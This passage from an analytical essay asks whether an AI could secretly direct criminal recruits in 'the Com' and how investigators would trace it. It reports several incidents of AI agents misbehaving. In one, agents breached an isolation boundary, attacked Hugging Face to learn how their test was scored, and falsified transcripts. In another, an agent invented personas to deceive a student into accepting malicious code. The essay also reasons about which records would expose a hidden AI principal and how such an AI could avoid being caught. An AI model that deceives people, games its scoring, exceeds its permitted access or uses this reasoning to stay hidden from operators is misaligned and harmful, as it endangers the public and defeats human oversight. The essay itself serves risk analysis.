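| A plea bargain | An intermediary may name him | An intermediary may name an account |
| Saved chats and seized phones | Contain his instructions if he sent them that way | Contain its instructions, since it cannot meet anyone in person |
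| Payments | May lead to him | May lead to whoever's money it uses |
| Platform accounts | Login records may lead to his devices | Login records may lead to the computer it runs on |
| Recruits who talk | May know his name or his employer | Probably know a handle |
| An AI company's usage records | Useful only if he uses that company's AI | May contain its instructions and its reasoning |

Records on other people's devices are at least as dangerous to an AI as to a person. An AI has to send every instruction through some device, whereas the garden-centre owner could meet Heron in a car park and leave no record. At the seizure rate used earlier, police would have a 45% chance of seizing a leader's phone within two years.

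The phone might show that somebody outside the group was giving orders, but not who it was. That also happened with EL, the handler in the Starmer arson case, but investigators there were right to look for a person. Detectives who traced an AI's payments and logins might find the man who owns the computer and conclude that he gave the orders. He would have trouble convincing them otherwise, especially if the AI had been spending his money.

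### What a company's records can show

When a company hosts a model, every message to it and every reply passes through the company's computers. If the company keeps them, it may have a single record of the whole arrangement, which no human principal leaves. Investigators had such records after the Hugging Face incident.

OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep apart, to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages on a shared board. Around 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mostly to try to learn how the test was scored. The agents directed one another, and no people took orders from them.

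Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what had happened. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on a copy of the board with about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files, and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did, including the reasoning the agents wrote out as they went. By matching messages to transcripts, the researchers could tell which agent had written a message, which agents had read it and what each did next. To check their coverage, they traced 100 random messages back to the agents that wrote them, and estimated that their transcripts included the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity.

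This let them trace orders to their source. One agent had given out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that received them often passed work on to others. Of 30 agents picked at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with that agent. The leaked chats alone aren't enough to do this for 764, because they show the orders Trippy gave but not any he may have received elsewhere.

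Outsiders had less evidence. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* (2026) reports that Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions from its own logs and from logs the agents had left on another machine. A separate team of security researchers retrieved 510 files from public storage the agents had used. Those files covered less than nine hours of an attack that lasted more than four days. A victim can use such material to reconstruct much of what an attacker did, but it contains far less about who assigned the work and why.

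Even OpenAI's records had weaknesses. They were far too long for three people to read, so the researchers used AI agents to search them, and sometimes took a long time to notice the agents' errors. One researcher jokingly called the process a "slop-vestigation", according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). The search agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as had about 5% of the agents in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the model had misled them. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified. The falsifications they found were small and obvious tests, but subtler ones would have been harder to spot.

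A company also has to look at its records before they can expose a hidden principal. OpenAI's agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, and on 4 July their traffic caused an outage that led to a security investigation. Someone using a hosted model to run a few chats would cause no outage, so a company might hold evidence of a hidden principal for months without knowing it.

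None of the 1,200 agents informed on the others, and Wijk and colleagues found only three to six that considered alerting a human. The agents ignored one another's requests to wait, overwrote one another's work and sometimes posted under one another's names, but they complained only to the board. If 1,200 people each leaked at the illustrative rate of 0.2 a year, there would be a 96% chance of at least one leak within five days. This comparison makes the agents look somewhat more loyal than they were, since some saw no way to reach a human and others thought reporting wasn't their task. Still, an AI that used other agents as intermediaries might face much less danger from quarrels than a human principal in the Com does, though it would also create a far more complete written record.

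That record may be out of reach if the model runs on private hardware. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds. Anyone with powerful enough computers can then run the model without the developer seeing the conversations. Any usage records would be only on the owner's machine, which police would have to find. They might trace it through payments or login records, as they would with a human principal. The machine could hold as much evidence as a leader's phone, or more.

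### Whether recruits would notice

People often can't tell a machine from a person in a short written conversation. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had each participant chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, then decide which was the person. They ran the experiment once with undergraduates and once with people recruited online. Participants who couldn't tell the two apart would pick the machine as the person half the time.

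Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the real people. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1 56% of the time, which was not significantly different from how often they picked the real people it was compared with. The rates were 21% for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and 23% for ELIZA, a simple program based on one from the 1960s.

The two successful models were told to play a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Without that role, GPT-4.5 was judged human only 36% of the time. Such a person would fit easily into most Com chats. LLaMa-3.1, one of the two successful models, also has public weights, so it can run on private hardware.

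A later experiment got a similar result in Finnish, although its designers had expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports 36 games, in which judges gave 178 assessments and were undecided in 24% of them. In their final judgements they were undecided in only three games (8%), but they were right in 17 and wrong in 16. The sample is too small to show that judges were guessing, because the result is also compatible with judges who are right twice as often as they are wrong.

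A recruit might deal with a principal for months, so he has many more chances to notice something than he would in a five-minute test. If he had a 1% chance of becoming suspicious each day, a test that short would almost never detect it, but the chance of his becoming suspicious within 180 days would be 84%. He can also compare notes with other members, and he may remember a promise or a story that the account later contradicts.

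Other differences make a recruit less likely to notice that he is dealing with an AI. The participants in both experiments knew that a machine might be involved and were trying to catch it, while a teenager in a Telegram chat is usually thinking about something else. He also has no human beside the machine to compare it with. Models have changed since GPT-4.5, and a five-minute test can't show how well a newer one would pass as human for six months. Even a recruit who became suspicious might not care as long as the money kept arriving.

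### The student who argued with two accounts

At least one person has mistaken an AI agent for a human adversary outside experiments designed to test for that mistake. In late July 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, gave agents a hacking challenge with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations that went beyond the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

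In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It looked up the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used those identities to pressure one maintainer to accept the code.

Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, came across the code and posted a warning. Reuters' *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'* reports that two users, both of them actually the agent, then explained to him at length why he was wrong. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that he began to doubt himself, so he ran the code in an isolated environment and confirmed that it was malicious. He had some help from Claude, another of Anthropic's AI models. The project's developer then refused the code.

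Nobody had instructed the agent to deceive people. AISI thinks it did so because it was persistently pursuing a hard task, and in some runs a setup mistake made it look to the agent as if no legitimate solution existed. So there is at least one documented attempt by an AI to get a person to do something through deception no human had chosen. The attempt failed because Demir tested the code instead of judging which user sounded more trustworthy.

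A trained programmer who argued with the agent in public exposed what it was doing, but he didn't know it was an AI. "I actually thought it was a human because it was clearly lying to me," he told Reuters. He learned otherwise only when AISI contacted him. AISI's own discovery didn't depend on him and began with an alert about unusual data leaving one of its systems. He could contribute two handles, and the rest of the information came from the operator's records.

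This evidence is a limited guide to the Com. AISI says the behaviour occurred a few times under very specific conditions, and AISI does not yet know when the agent understood it was dealing with real people. The agent was trying to get one approval from a stranger. Keeping a group of teenagers obedient for a year is a different task, and nobody has shown that an agent can do it or has tried to.

Demir was also in a better position than a recruit because he could test the code. A member ordered to break a window has nothing comparable to test. If police arrest that member and he never suspected an AI, he can give them a handle, some messages and perhaps details of a payment.

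If he did suspect an AI and says so, his claim sounds like an excuse, and it shifts the blame to something no court can try. Prosecutors would want the same kind of proof as they would for a foreign intelligence service. Messages that read as if a machine had written them would not be enough, because a human leader could have used a chatbot to write or translate them.

### Whether an AI would want such recruits

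An AI would need machines or people to act in the physical world, and the people who sell violence in IRL Com are as cheap and replaceable as Russia's recruits. An AI could keep up hundreds of conversations at once, so it would lose little when police arrested one member. It could also check what everybody had done more easily than a human leader because it wouldn't need to sleep, though Shapiro's trade-off would still apply to the messages this checking produced.

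Teenagers have much less to offer an AI for hacking. The agents that attacked Hugging Face got in without human help, and they cooperated with each other more readily than Com members do. Some agreed to experiments that would almost certainly make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the others. One agent accepted "permadeath" when another asked it to. An AI that can get this kind of cooperation from copies of itself has little reason to recruit a teenager who wants to be paid and will probably boast about the job.

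Unreliable recruits might also deter a careful AI, as they would a careful human principal. It can't be imprisoned, but its operators could shut it down or take away its access if they found out. How much that matters to it depends on its goals. An AI with a plan that takes years would have a strong reason to avoid anyone who might attract the police. An agent trying to finish a task by tonight may not care about being discovered next month.

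The two incidents give mixed evidence about whether today's agents are inclined to use people. One agent in the Hugging Face attack proposed to the others that it email a real researcher to ask for access to some data. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent dropped it. AISI's agent had no colleague to object and repeatedly wrote to real people. Neither incident involved an attempt to recruit anyone for the long term.

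Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents often reasoned about getting past automated checks but only rarely and weakly about escaping human notice, although the search could have missed cleverer attempts. Agents like these would make poor hidden principals. To direct a Com group in secret for a year, an AI would have to plan much further ahead than they did and guard more carefully against human discovery.

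The Com would be most useful to an AI that wanted to cause damage in the physical world and did not mind losing the people who carried it out. The AI could buy single acts at posted prices, like any other customer.
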